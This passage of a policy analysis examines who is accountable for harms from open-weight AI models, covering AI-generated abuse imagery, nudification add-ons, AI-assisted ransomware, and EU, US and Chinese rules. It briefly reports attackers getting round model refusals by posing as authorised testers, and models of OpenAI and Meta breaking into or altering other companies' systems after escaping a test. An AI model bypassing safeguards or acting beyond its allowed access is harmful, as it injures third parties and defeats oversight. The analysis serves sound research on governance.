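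The loss matters most for people who would have followed the rules. Suppose the original dental model had a licence that banned medical advice, but the second volunteer's page listed only an MIT licence. A careful software company would probably have chosen another model if it had seen the ban, but the MIT licence appeared to give it permission to go ahead.

The missing ban also makes it harder to judge the company afterwards, because blame depends partly on what people knew. The company would struggle to justify ignoring a ban it had seen. If it saw only the MIT label, it has a better excuse, although a court or regulator could still ask why it never looked up the original model. More of the blame then falls on whoever removed the ban, who may be an anonymous volunteer with no money.

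Even if the rules and warnings travel with the model, a developer can ban medical use, do nothing to find violations, and later point to the ban when somebody is hurt. The ban would help show that the software company had misused the model, but it would also give the developer an excuse for not having tested the model on medical questions.

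## What harm has been traced to open-weight models, and who answered for it?

A developer has to defend itself only if someone traces the harm to its model, and investigators have rarely done so. They have had the most success with sexual images, partly because offenders in online forums discuss which models they use.

### Images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to remove them. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse that its analysts assessed in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the analysts found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025.

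These totals include images from every kind of model, open or closed. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, they also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports. Some of the increase in videos may therefore come from better searching. Open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, according to the same page.

Evidence about which models offenders prefer comes mainly from the offenders themselves. IWF calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice", because the models run offline and nobody moderates what they produce. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, since the company could keep records that identify them. This suggests monitoring deters at least some offenders, although people who post in such forums are probably more careful than most.

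Many offenders use small add-on files, known as LoRAs, that change what a larger image model produces. A person can make one on a home computer with a few dozen photographs. In December 2025, the IWF's analysts found 202 custom models on a single forum, including some that reproduce the faces of known abuse victims. Using a LoRA normally requires the larger model's weights, so these cases involve open weights, even though the totals above do not count open-weight cases separately.

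One victim is a woman the IWF calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and the photographs spread online. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained add-ons on those photographs and given the add-ons away free. The people who made the add-ons are modifiers, and everyone who runs one harms her again. Both groups are hard to find because they can share the files privately and run them without connecting to a host.

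When the authorities do find someone, they mostly prosecute the user. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man accused of making AI-generated abuse images with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, but did not charge the model's developer. According to IWF, the US district court ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of such images, but not their production. Britain has also made it a crime to adapt or distribute models designed to produce these images, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

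### Fake nude pictures of real people

Similar add-ons produce fake nude pictures of adults. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one Hugging Face user had uploaded more than a dozen of them. The targets included sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. The files modified an image model used mainly for pornography. Hugging Face hosted them without an age check, although its rules forbid sexual content made without consent.

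Transformer found the tools but could not show how many pictures people had made with them. The anonymous uploader and anyone who downloaded the files seem to have faced no consequences. At the time, neither Britain nor the US had a law in force that explicitly banned distributing such tools, though Britain had passed one. The story does not mention whoever trained the underlying model.

Hugging Face at least faced questions from journalists, who are one of the forums in Bovens's definition of accountability. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that, after an earlier investigation, the company had removed some of the models in question but had not banned the people who uploaded many of them. Most of those accounts still seemed to exist a year later. The company did not reply to Transformer's new questions before publication, and journalists can't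 compel a host to answer, though they can damage its reputation.

Hugging Face also lets people run models in its cloud, on pages called Spaces. In June 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics tested the most popular image-editing models there with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven of the nine removed her top on request, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) also monitored requests from real visitors. About 73% were sexual, and most of those sought to undress or sexualise a person, nearly always a woman. In 6.7% of cases the target was a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces it examined showed any sign of checking the resulting pictures.

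Hugging Face provides the cloud service that produces these pictures, so it could filter requests even if the models are open-weight. The companies behind "nudify" apps and websites could do the same, since they run a model themselves and often charge for each picture. They are easier to sue than an anonymous person who modified a model. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites in August 2024. US authorities have also seized several websites that host deepfakes, according to a WIRED report reposted by jitendra.co.

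Many of the worst cases can't serve as evidence for or against open weights because nobody has established which model was used. In 2024, people in South Korea circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of pupils, students and soldiers on Telegram. IWF reports that teenagers made up more than 80% of those arrested, but its account does not identify the models they used. In Britain, a service that helps children get explicit pictures of themselves removed received 420 reports of faked or altered images in 2026 by early October, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). It received 397 in all of 2025. A child who makes such a report usually cannot know what software made the image.

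The evidence is somewhat better that open models have widened the range of victims. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, links open-source tools to a shift in victims from celebrities towards ordinary people. An ordinary victim is also less likely than a member of Congress to persuade a journalist to investigate.

### Cyberattacks

Investigators of a cyberattack usually see the victim's computers, not the attacker's, so they can tell which model the attacker used only if some evidence reveals it.

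In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malicious software called LameHug that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write commands, then ran them on the victim's computer. The link to the model was unusually clear because the model's name appeared in the software's code, and the software's requests went through Hugging Face's servers. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence.

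Several more cases came to light in the autumn of 2026. Two involved ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The table draws on two 2026 articles from The Hacker News, *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* and *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, and on *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (2026), a survey by BushidoToken, a researcher who tracks ransomware gangs.

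| Attackers | What they did | Models involved | What gave them away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners of the INC and The Gentlemen ransomware gangs | Targeted about 62 organisations and stole data | Claude Opus (closed) and Kimi (open-weight) | They left a server open, with 8,257 messages on it |
| A suspected China-linked group | Took control of 25 servers, three of them in a US government-affiliated network | Claude Code (closed), DeepSeek and Kimi (open-weight) | Investigators recovered its files, including settings for its AI tools |
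| n0n, a new ransomware gang | Used AI coding agents to assist its attacks | Models with their refusals removed | Researchers traced more than $7,000 in payments for AI services |

None of these cases is a simple example of harm from a downloaded model. The partners of INC and The Gentlemen reached their models through OpenRouter, a paid service that passes requests to many models, and spent about $23,900 there. OpenRouter could have closed their account. When a model refused, the operator usually described the attack as an authorised security test and tried again. A person also approved each step.

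The attackers in the first two cases could use both closed and open-weight models, so it is hard to estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. If Kimi's weights had never been published, the same people might have relied more on Claude.

In the second case, the Israeli security firm Dream found Claude Code installed on the attackers' machines and a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi. It also noticed that nearly 40 of the attackers' scripts had a consistent structure and commenting style, which suggested AI had helped write them. But these clues can't establish which model, if any, wrote the code that broke into the servers.

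Other reports are vaguer still. Takeda (2026), in *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026*, writes that the Qilin gang "appeared to use AI". Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, describes an attack in which a person and an AI agent split the work. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) mentions signs of AI agents in an attack on a European government body. Determining whether publishing weights caused harm requires knowing which model the attackers used and how they got access to it.

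Public accounts of these attacks mostly describe suspected groups rather than people facing trial. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, do not seem to have been sanctioned over the attacks either. Even if a government wanted to hold a developer responsible, a settings file naming that developer would be poor evidence of what its model had contributed.

BushidoToken found little public evidence that the most successful ransomware gangs use AI agents to run their attacks. Such gangs often buy access to a company's network from other criminals, and an erratic agent might set off alarms there. The powerful chips needed to run a large model privately are also hard to import into Russia. BushidoToken thinks these gangs probably do use local models for less noticeable jobs, such as writing phishing messages and sorting stolen documents. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because such use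 would leave almost no trace.

### Lambert and the wave of October 2026

In early October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and favours open models, argued that critics had exaggerated the danger. GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but saw them as an existing trend speeding up. He considered the warning that open-weight models would cripple the internet a testable prediction that was likely to be wrong.

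*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists serious flaws that were made public within about a week later that month, a period some people called "Black October". They included PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in a programming language that many websites use, and others in GitLab, where companies store their code. Somebody also accidentally posted a set of Linux flaws in the wrong group chat.

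Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by his earlier argument but was nervous about it, and noted that he was not a security expert. He admitted that he should have explained what he meant by "fine". He now used the word to mean an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, and he gave more credit to people who had warned of that. He still thought some had exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

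The October wave of disclosures is weaker evidence against Lambert's first argument than it may seem. A disclosure means somebody found a flaw and reported it, which is often good for defenders. The number of disclosures also doesn't show whether models found the flaws, or which ones. But criminals can use a flaw once it is public, while many people still haven't installed the fix. The group that Dream investigated did this with PHP2Shell, five days before Lambert's second article. The open-weight models in the group's tools were from DeepSeek and Moonshot, so that attack isn't evidence about GLM-5.3.

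Lambert also discussed an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. He pointed out that finding the flaw was only one step, because an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. However, criminals are already good at persuading people to click on links. The experiment harmed nobody, but it is good evidence of what the model can do for an attacker.

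A lack of skill may have held attackers back more than a lack of access to models. In June, after the release of GLM-5.2, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's refusals. He added that much of the AI-written attack software he had seen in real use wasn't very good. More capable models have come out since, so his assessment of the software may already be out of date.

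### Ordinary mistakes

The incidents above all involve somebody who wanted to do harm. Well-documented cases of unintended harm, as in the dental example, are hard to find.

Such a case could easily go unnoticed. The hospital would record the drug and the dose but might never ask where the patient got the advice. If the patient complained, the practice would contact the software company, which could correct the assistant and settle privately. The patient would probably never learn that an open-weight model was involved.

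A person who runs a model on their own laptop leaves even less evidence. If they follow bad advice about a medicine or a tax return, they have no provider to complain to, and they may blame themselves and delete the conversation. With a closed service, the company may still have the conversation, and a grieving family knows whom to sue. Closed models could therefore look more harmful than open-weight ones in court records and news reports even if both made the same number of mistakes.

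It's also possible that ordinary failures of open-weight models really are uncommon. Closed chatbots probably have far more users without technical knowledge, while people who install a model at home may be more sceptical of its output. But many people now use open-weight models inside other companies' products without knowing it, and they are no likelier than anyone else to be sceptical.

### Why so little can be traced

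When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no record of it, and a criminal has good reason not to keep one. One security executive told Axios that an attacker can run GLM-5.2 locally with "zero visibility to any provider or defender".

The output may not show which model produced it either. Image files sometimes contain the names of the model and add-ons used to make them, but the IWF notes that people can often remove this information. A phishing email or code usually has no such label. Even if investigators identify the original model, they may not know which of its derivatives the person used.

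Few people in the chain have to report a harmful mistake, so public records rely heavily on journalists and researchers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on news articles. Its entry on the AI Forensics study, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (OECD, 2026), has an AI-generated summary and a classification based on an article's account of the seven tools that complied. One entry like this may represent thousands of real pictures, while a poisoning that no reporter hears about doesn't appear. Counting entries is therefore a poor way to compare open-weight models with closed ones.

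How much the lack of evidence shows depends on how likely investigators are to trace the harm if it happens. Suppose they can identify the model in one serious cyberattack out of ten, which is an invented figure. If attackers used GLM-5.3 in n separate attacks, the chance that none would be traced to it is:

Chance of no traced attacks = 0.9^n

The chance of finding nothing is 59% for five attacks, 35% for ten and 4% for thirty. On these assumptions, finding nothing would be unsurprising after ten attacks but very unlikely after a hundred. The real chance of tracing an attack within a month or so is probably lower than assumed, because investigations take time, which would make the lack of evidence less informative.

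Lambert's argument works better against predictions of catastrophe. If hackers had shut down payments or hospitals across a whole country in September, everyone would have noticed, whichever model they had used. Nothing like this happened, which is good evidence that GLM-5.3 did not cause such an attack. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model made ordinary fraud and extortion easier to commit, since those crimes were already common and additional ones are hard to identify.

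Harm from mistakes such as a wrong dose may almost never be traceable to a particular model. If so, the lack of traced cases is almost no evidence of how often people get hurt, and it can't support a claim that the harm is widespread.

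## Who has legal duties before any harm occurs?

Investigators can rarely tell which model contributed to a harm, so a law that applies only after harm occurs will miss many cases. Other laws impose duties before then, so a regulator can check early on whether a developer tested its model or whether a company told its customers they were talking to a machine.

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties of this kind. It came into force in August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. The Act has separate rules for models and for the products that contain them, which it calls AI systems. In the dental example, the developer is the provider of a model, the software company is the provider of a system, and the practice is a deployer. The two volunteers are harder to classify.

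### What the EU requires of developers

The Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose models. As a rough guide, the European Commission, which enforces these rules, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce language, images or video. Training a model with about a billion weights typically exceeds that threshold, so the rules cover most well-known open-weight chatbots. They also apply to developers outside the EU that make a model available there.

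A developer remains the provider even if it uploads the model to someone else's repository, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. For example, Hugging Face does not take over Z.ai's duties by storing its files.

Developers of open-source models can claim an exemption from some duties:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
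|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

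A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it and the developer does not charge for it. Freshfields notes that banning commercial use or charging companies with many users disqualifies a model. Meta's Llama licences would probably fail because they make companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for separate permission. Developers can still impose reasonable safety restrictions and offer optional paid services, such as access to the model on their own servers.

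The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and are transparent by nature. The weights alone would be poor documentation, so the developer must also publish information on the model's structure and use, including its capabilities and limits. The dental software company could in principle read online what the developer of a closed model would have to send it, but model cards often give only general warnings about safety.

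The exemption does not apply if a model has systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones.

Ending the exemption there makes sense because openness can replace some paperwork but not a safety test. Publicly describing a model that can break into company networks doesn't prevent it from doing so. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen before training ends. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for open-source models because compliance may be harder after release.

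Developers of models with systemic risk must also track and report serious incidents. This is hard with open weights because developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies. They may have to rely on news reports and complaints.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

The European Commission gives modifiers the same duties as developers only in exceptional cases, even though fine-tuning can change a model's safety. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

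Some modifiers won't know that original figure or be able to estimate it. According to Freshfields, they should use a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't.

The arithmetic shows how rarely this will happen. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. The total is therefore roughly:

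Training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose the first volunteer in the dental example then fine-tuned this model on 100 million tokens of medical conversations, or about 75 million words.

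| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Point at which a modifier becomes a provider | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| The same point if the original figure is unknown | About 80 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| The volunteer's fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.2 × 10^19 |

The volunteer would need to do 50,000 times as much training to become a provider, and about 800 times as much even under the fallback threshold. The second volunteer, who only compressed the model, may have done no training at all.

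Fine-tuning experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Hawkins and colleagues showed that changes far below these thresholds can make a model less safe. The thresholds measure the amount of training, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed.

The Commission set the threshold high so that most people can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". To include the volunteer's fine-tuning, the EU would have to lower the threshold from a third of the original training to less than a thousandth of one per cent. People upload so many derivatives to Hugging Face that a huge number of hobbyists would then have to file paperwork, more than any regulator could read.

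Nobody then has a duty under the model rules to retest the medical version, because the developer's duties concern the model it released and the volunteers have no duties as providers. If a modifier does cross the threshold, the Commission expects documentation only of the changes and the new training data. The software company could learn from that what the volunteers had done, but not whether the model still gave safe answers.

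The one-third rule is also not certain to hold. Freshfields explains that the legal test is whether someone has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and computing power is a convenient way to estimate that. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could decide that a small amount of training was significant. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so modifiers will probably follow them until a court disagrees.

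Some volunteers may also fall outside the Act because a provider must put a model on the market "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it charges nothing. A company that gives away a model to attract customers meets that condition, but a person who uploads one as a hobby may not.

### Duties that come with a product

The AI Act's rules for AI systems apply further down the supply chain. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, includes an exemption for systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency rules. People who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers. Most of the hobbyists whose Ollama servers SentinelLABS found on the internet therefore seem to have no such duties, even though a stranger could misuse their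 servers.

The dental software company sells its product, so it can't use the open-source exemption. Since August 2026 its assistant has had to tell patients that they are talking to an AI. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that companies that build such systems must design this notice into them and mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Businesses that publish deepfakes must label them.

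The patient would not have learned from any of this that the dose was wrong. More relevant rules require risk management, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems. A chatbot that only books appointments is probably not high-risk. But if the company sold the assistant as a source of medical advice, the assistant could count as a medical device, and the Act treats many AI medical devices as high-risk.

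But in July 2026 the EU delayed those rules by amending the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Most of them were originally due to apply in August 2026. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until August 2028, the software company's duty to test doses must come from other law, such as the existing rules on medical devices.

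The AI Omnibus also weakened a duty that directly concerns governance capacity. Companies that provide or deploy AI systems previously had to ensure their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, without having to guarantee any particular level. For the dental practice, a short training course for the receptionist might be enough. EU lawmakers thought the stricter duty burdened small businesses too much, which is plausible, but small businesses are also the least likely to employ anyone who understands the system.

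When the high-risk rules apply, information should pass along the supply chain more reliably. If one company turns another's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, it becomes the new provider. The original provider must then tell it about known limitations and failures and give it the technical access it needs for testing. But the original provider can easily avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, which a cautious lawyer would do in every licence.

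Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system must also agree in writing to provide the information and help that its provider needs. The AI Omnibus exempts suppliers of free, open-source parts, unless the part is a general-purpose model. In principle, a company that built a high-risk medical assistant on GLM-5.3 would need a written agreement with Z.ai. It isn't obvious how a small firm that simply downloaded the model would get one, unless developers publish a standard agreement for everyone.

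### The ban on undressing tools

The AI Omnibus added one rule that addresses a well-documented harm from open-weight models. The newest of the nine banned practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

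A provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market if the system's purpose is to make such images, as with a "nudify" app. A provider also breaks it by putting a system on the market without reasonable safeguards if such images are a reasonably foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such images.

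The condition about technical modification will be important for open weights. If a developer releases an image model that refuses to undress people, and somebody spends a week retraining it to remove the refusals, the developer has a good defence. The defence is less clear if the user only has to load a small add-on file that someone else has made. That takes a few clicks, and offenders already share such files on forums, so a court might reasonably decide that a developer should foresee this kind of modification.

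The regulation's preamble suggests that EU lawmakers considered open releases. Among the possible safeguards, it lists cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, both of which stay with the weights. It also states that what counts as a reasonable response to misuse depends on how the provider distributed the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. A company can monitor its own image service for misuse, but if it published the weights, it might have to release a better version and warn people about the old one.

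Two groups may escape the ban. Anonymous hobbyists who upload add-ons may not be acting commercially, and they are hard to find anyway. People who make fake nudes at home for their own use seem to fall under the exemption for personal activity. They can still face criminal punishment, and according to the preamble, the ban doesn't prevent prosecution.

Hosts also have duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires them to give people a way to report illegal content and to deal with those reports. A host that removes undressing tools only after a complaint may therefore comply with that law. A company such as Hugging Face is in a less secure legal position when it runs the models in its own cloud, because it might then count as a provider of the system as well as a host.

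The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A two-person "nudify" business with a turnover of €500,000 would face at most €35,000. That might not be much of a deterrent, although regulators can also order its product off the market.

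### Who enforces the Act

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

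Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can investigate a model by demanding the same access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to turn off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. Anyone, including the Commission, can download the weights of an open-weight model, so these powers are most useful for examining what the public can't see, such as source code and unreleased versions.

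In an urgent case, the Commission can order a provider to stop offering a model before the Commission's investigation is finished. It needs initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage. Such an order could work well against a developer that has announced a release date, as Z.ai did two weeks before it published the GLM-5.3 weights. After publication, an order could remove the official copy but not the copies people had already downloaded.

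Early enforcement has been cautious. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report a provider. The dental software company could use this channel if a developer withheld information it had to supply, but not if the developer was exempt.

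*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. In an open letter described in the same newsletter, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Outsiders can repeat tests on an open-weight model, but they can't easily confirm how much computing power went into it, which determines whether the strictest rules apply automatically.

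Incident reports have already proved unreliable for closed models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post, 高 reports. OpenAI could at least see what its own models had done, but the developer of a downloaded model might learn about a similar attack only when the public does.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Most deployers answer instead to national authorities, many of which were not ready. A European Parliament briefing cited by 高 found that only eight of the 27 member states had named a contact point for market supervision by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025.

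### Two approaches in California

California nearly took a very different approach to modified models. In 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the models nor their derivatives created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable disasters.

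The bill would also have made anyone who fine-tuned a covered model responsible for the result as its developer, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model at the 10^26 threshold, that is 30% of the original training compute, almost the same as the EU's one-third rule.

The EU's guidelines and SB 1047 differ, however, on modifications below that threshold. Under the guidelines, a small modification creates no new provider. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care over the modified model. That responsibility would have covered a model whose refusals a volunteer had removed, at least where a disaster was a foreseeable result.

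Open-source developers objected to California's SB 1047, arguing that nobody can control what strangers do with published weights. Supporters answered that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. A developer might have met that standard by testing how easily people could remove a model's safeguards and withholding the model if it became too dangerous without them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 on different grounds, saying that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

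SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model that includes its intended uses, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

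SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and making a model available for others to modify counts as deploying it. But the law does not repeat the duty to take care over derivatives. Its revenue threshold also excludes some capable developers from the strictest duties. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was far below that threshold, so it would not have had to publish a risk plan in 2026 even if training GLM-5.3 had used enough computing power to bring the model under the law.

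New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's SB 53 after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law would help the dental patient much, because both concern disasters. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example also took only about a sixteenth of the computing power that would bring it under SB 53.

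Open-source developers have also persuaded California's lawmakers to change a law unrelated to AI models. The Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating systems to ask for a user's age and pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* why this suited Apple or Microsoft but not Linux, a free operating system that volunteers distribute in many versions, often without user accounts. In 2026, legislators exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, share and change it. Colorado did something similar.

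Slater concludes that legal duties should depend on what each party knows and controls. The principle is sensible, but the exemption of Linux from the age rules would be a poor template for open-weight AI. Those rules still work because most people use an operating system from a large company. Exempting every AI developer that uses a permissive licence would cover a company as valuable as Z.ai as well as volunteers, and there may be no other company in the chain that could do the safety testing instead.

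### Federal review in the United States

The US government reviews some advanced models before release, but participation is voluntary and officials have published little about how the review works. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says the review "apparently" excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies, which campaigned to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models.

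MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exclusion makes no sense. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration mistake during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why the decision to publish should exempt the new model from the tests its predecessor needed.

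Reviewers could test an open model with its safeguards removed, and so learn what it might do in the wrong hands while the developer could still decide not to publish it. This responds to the common objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can also fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models. The experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that they can, but the developer of a closed model can watch for this and cut off the customer.

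CAISI tests open-weight models after release. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 20 days after Z.ai released the weights. The results could help American companies decide whether to use the model, but they came too late to influence its release.

### China

Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models, so China's rules affect users everywhere. Its main binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies that run these services are responsible for the content the services generate. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also assess the service's security and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has also needed labels.

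These duties fall on whoever runs a service, and the 2023 rules exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on another developer's open-weight model therefore has its own duties, but they do not protect someone in the United States who downloads the same model.

China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, but it offers guidance and does not itself create legal duties. Version 2.0, from 2025, already warned that flaws in an open-source model can spread to models built on it, and that criminals can use open-source models to train malicious ones. Z.ai nevertheless presented the two-week delay of GLM-5.3 as its own safety decision.

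### Duties by role

The table shows the main duties in December 2026. The last row of the EU column covers both the company that sells an AI product and the business that uses it.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Copyright policy and summary of training data; documentation unless exempt; testing and incident reports if the model has systemic risk | Public report and incident reports above 10^26 operations; risk plan if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Security and content duties if it runs a public service |
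| Modifier | Usually none as a model provider, unless it uses more than a third of the original computing power; must not market an undressing tool | Usually none | The same as a developer if it runs a public service |
| Host | Must deal with reports of illegal content; may have more duties if it runs models itself | None under SB 53 for storing models | The same as a developer if it runs models for the public |
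| Deployer | Must support staff's understanding of AI; notices and labels for some uses; high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | None under SB 53 | Security, content and labelling duties for public services |

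## Who can be made to pay after harm occurs?

Fines under the AI Act or California's SB 53 go to governments. A patient who wants compensation has to claim it from somebody, usually by suing or threatening to sue.

In the dental example, suppose the overdose cost the patient $100,000 in hospital bills and lost wages, and a jury would add $200,000 for pain and lasting damage. The software company has five staff and sales of $500,000 a year. It advertised to practices that the assistant could answer questions about medicines, but it never tested the doses. The patient could try to sue the company, the practice, the two volunteers, Hugging Face or the developer.

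### Negligence in the United States

US injury law is mostly state law, and judges have developed much of it case by case. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. The harm must also be of a kind the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.

Showing that the software company owed a duty is the easy part of a claim against it. A California Legislature analysis explains, for example, that everyone in the state has a general duty not to injure others through carelessness. A company that sells advice about medicines can also foresee that a wrong dose might hurt someone.

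For breach, some courts use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant was careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

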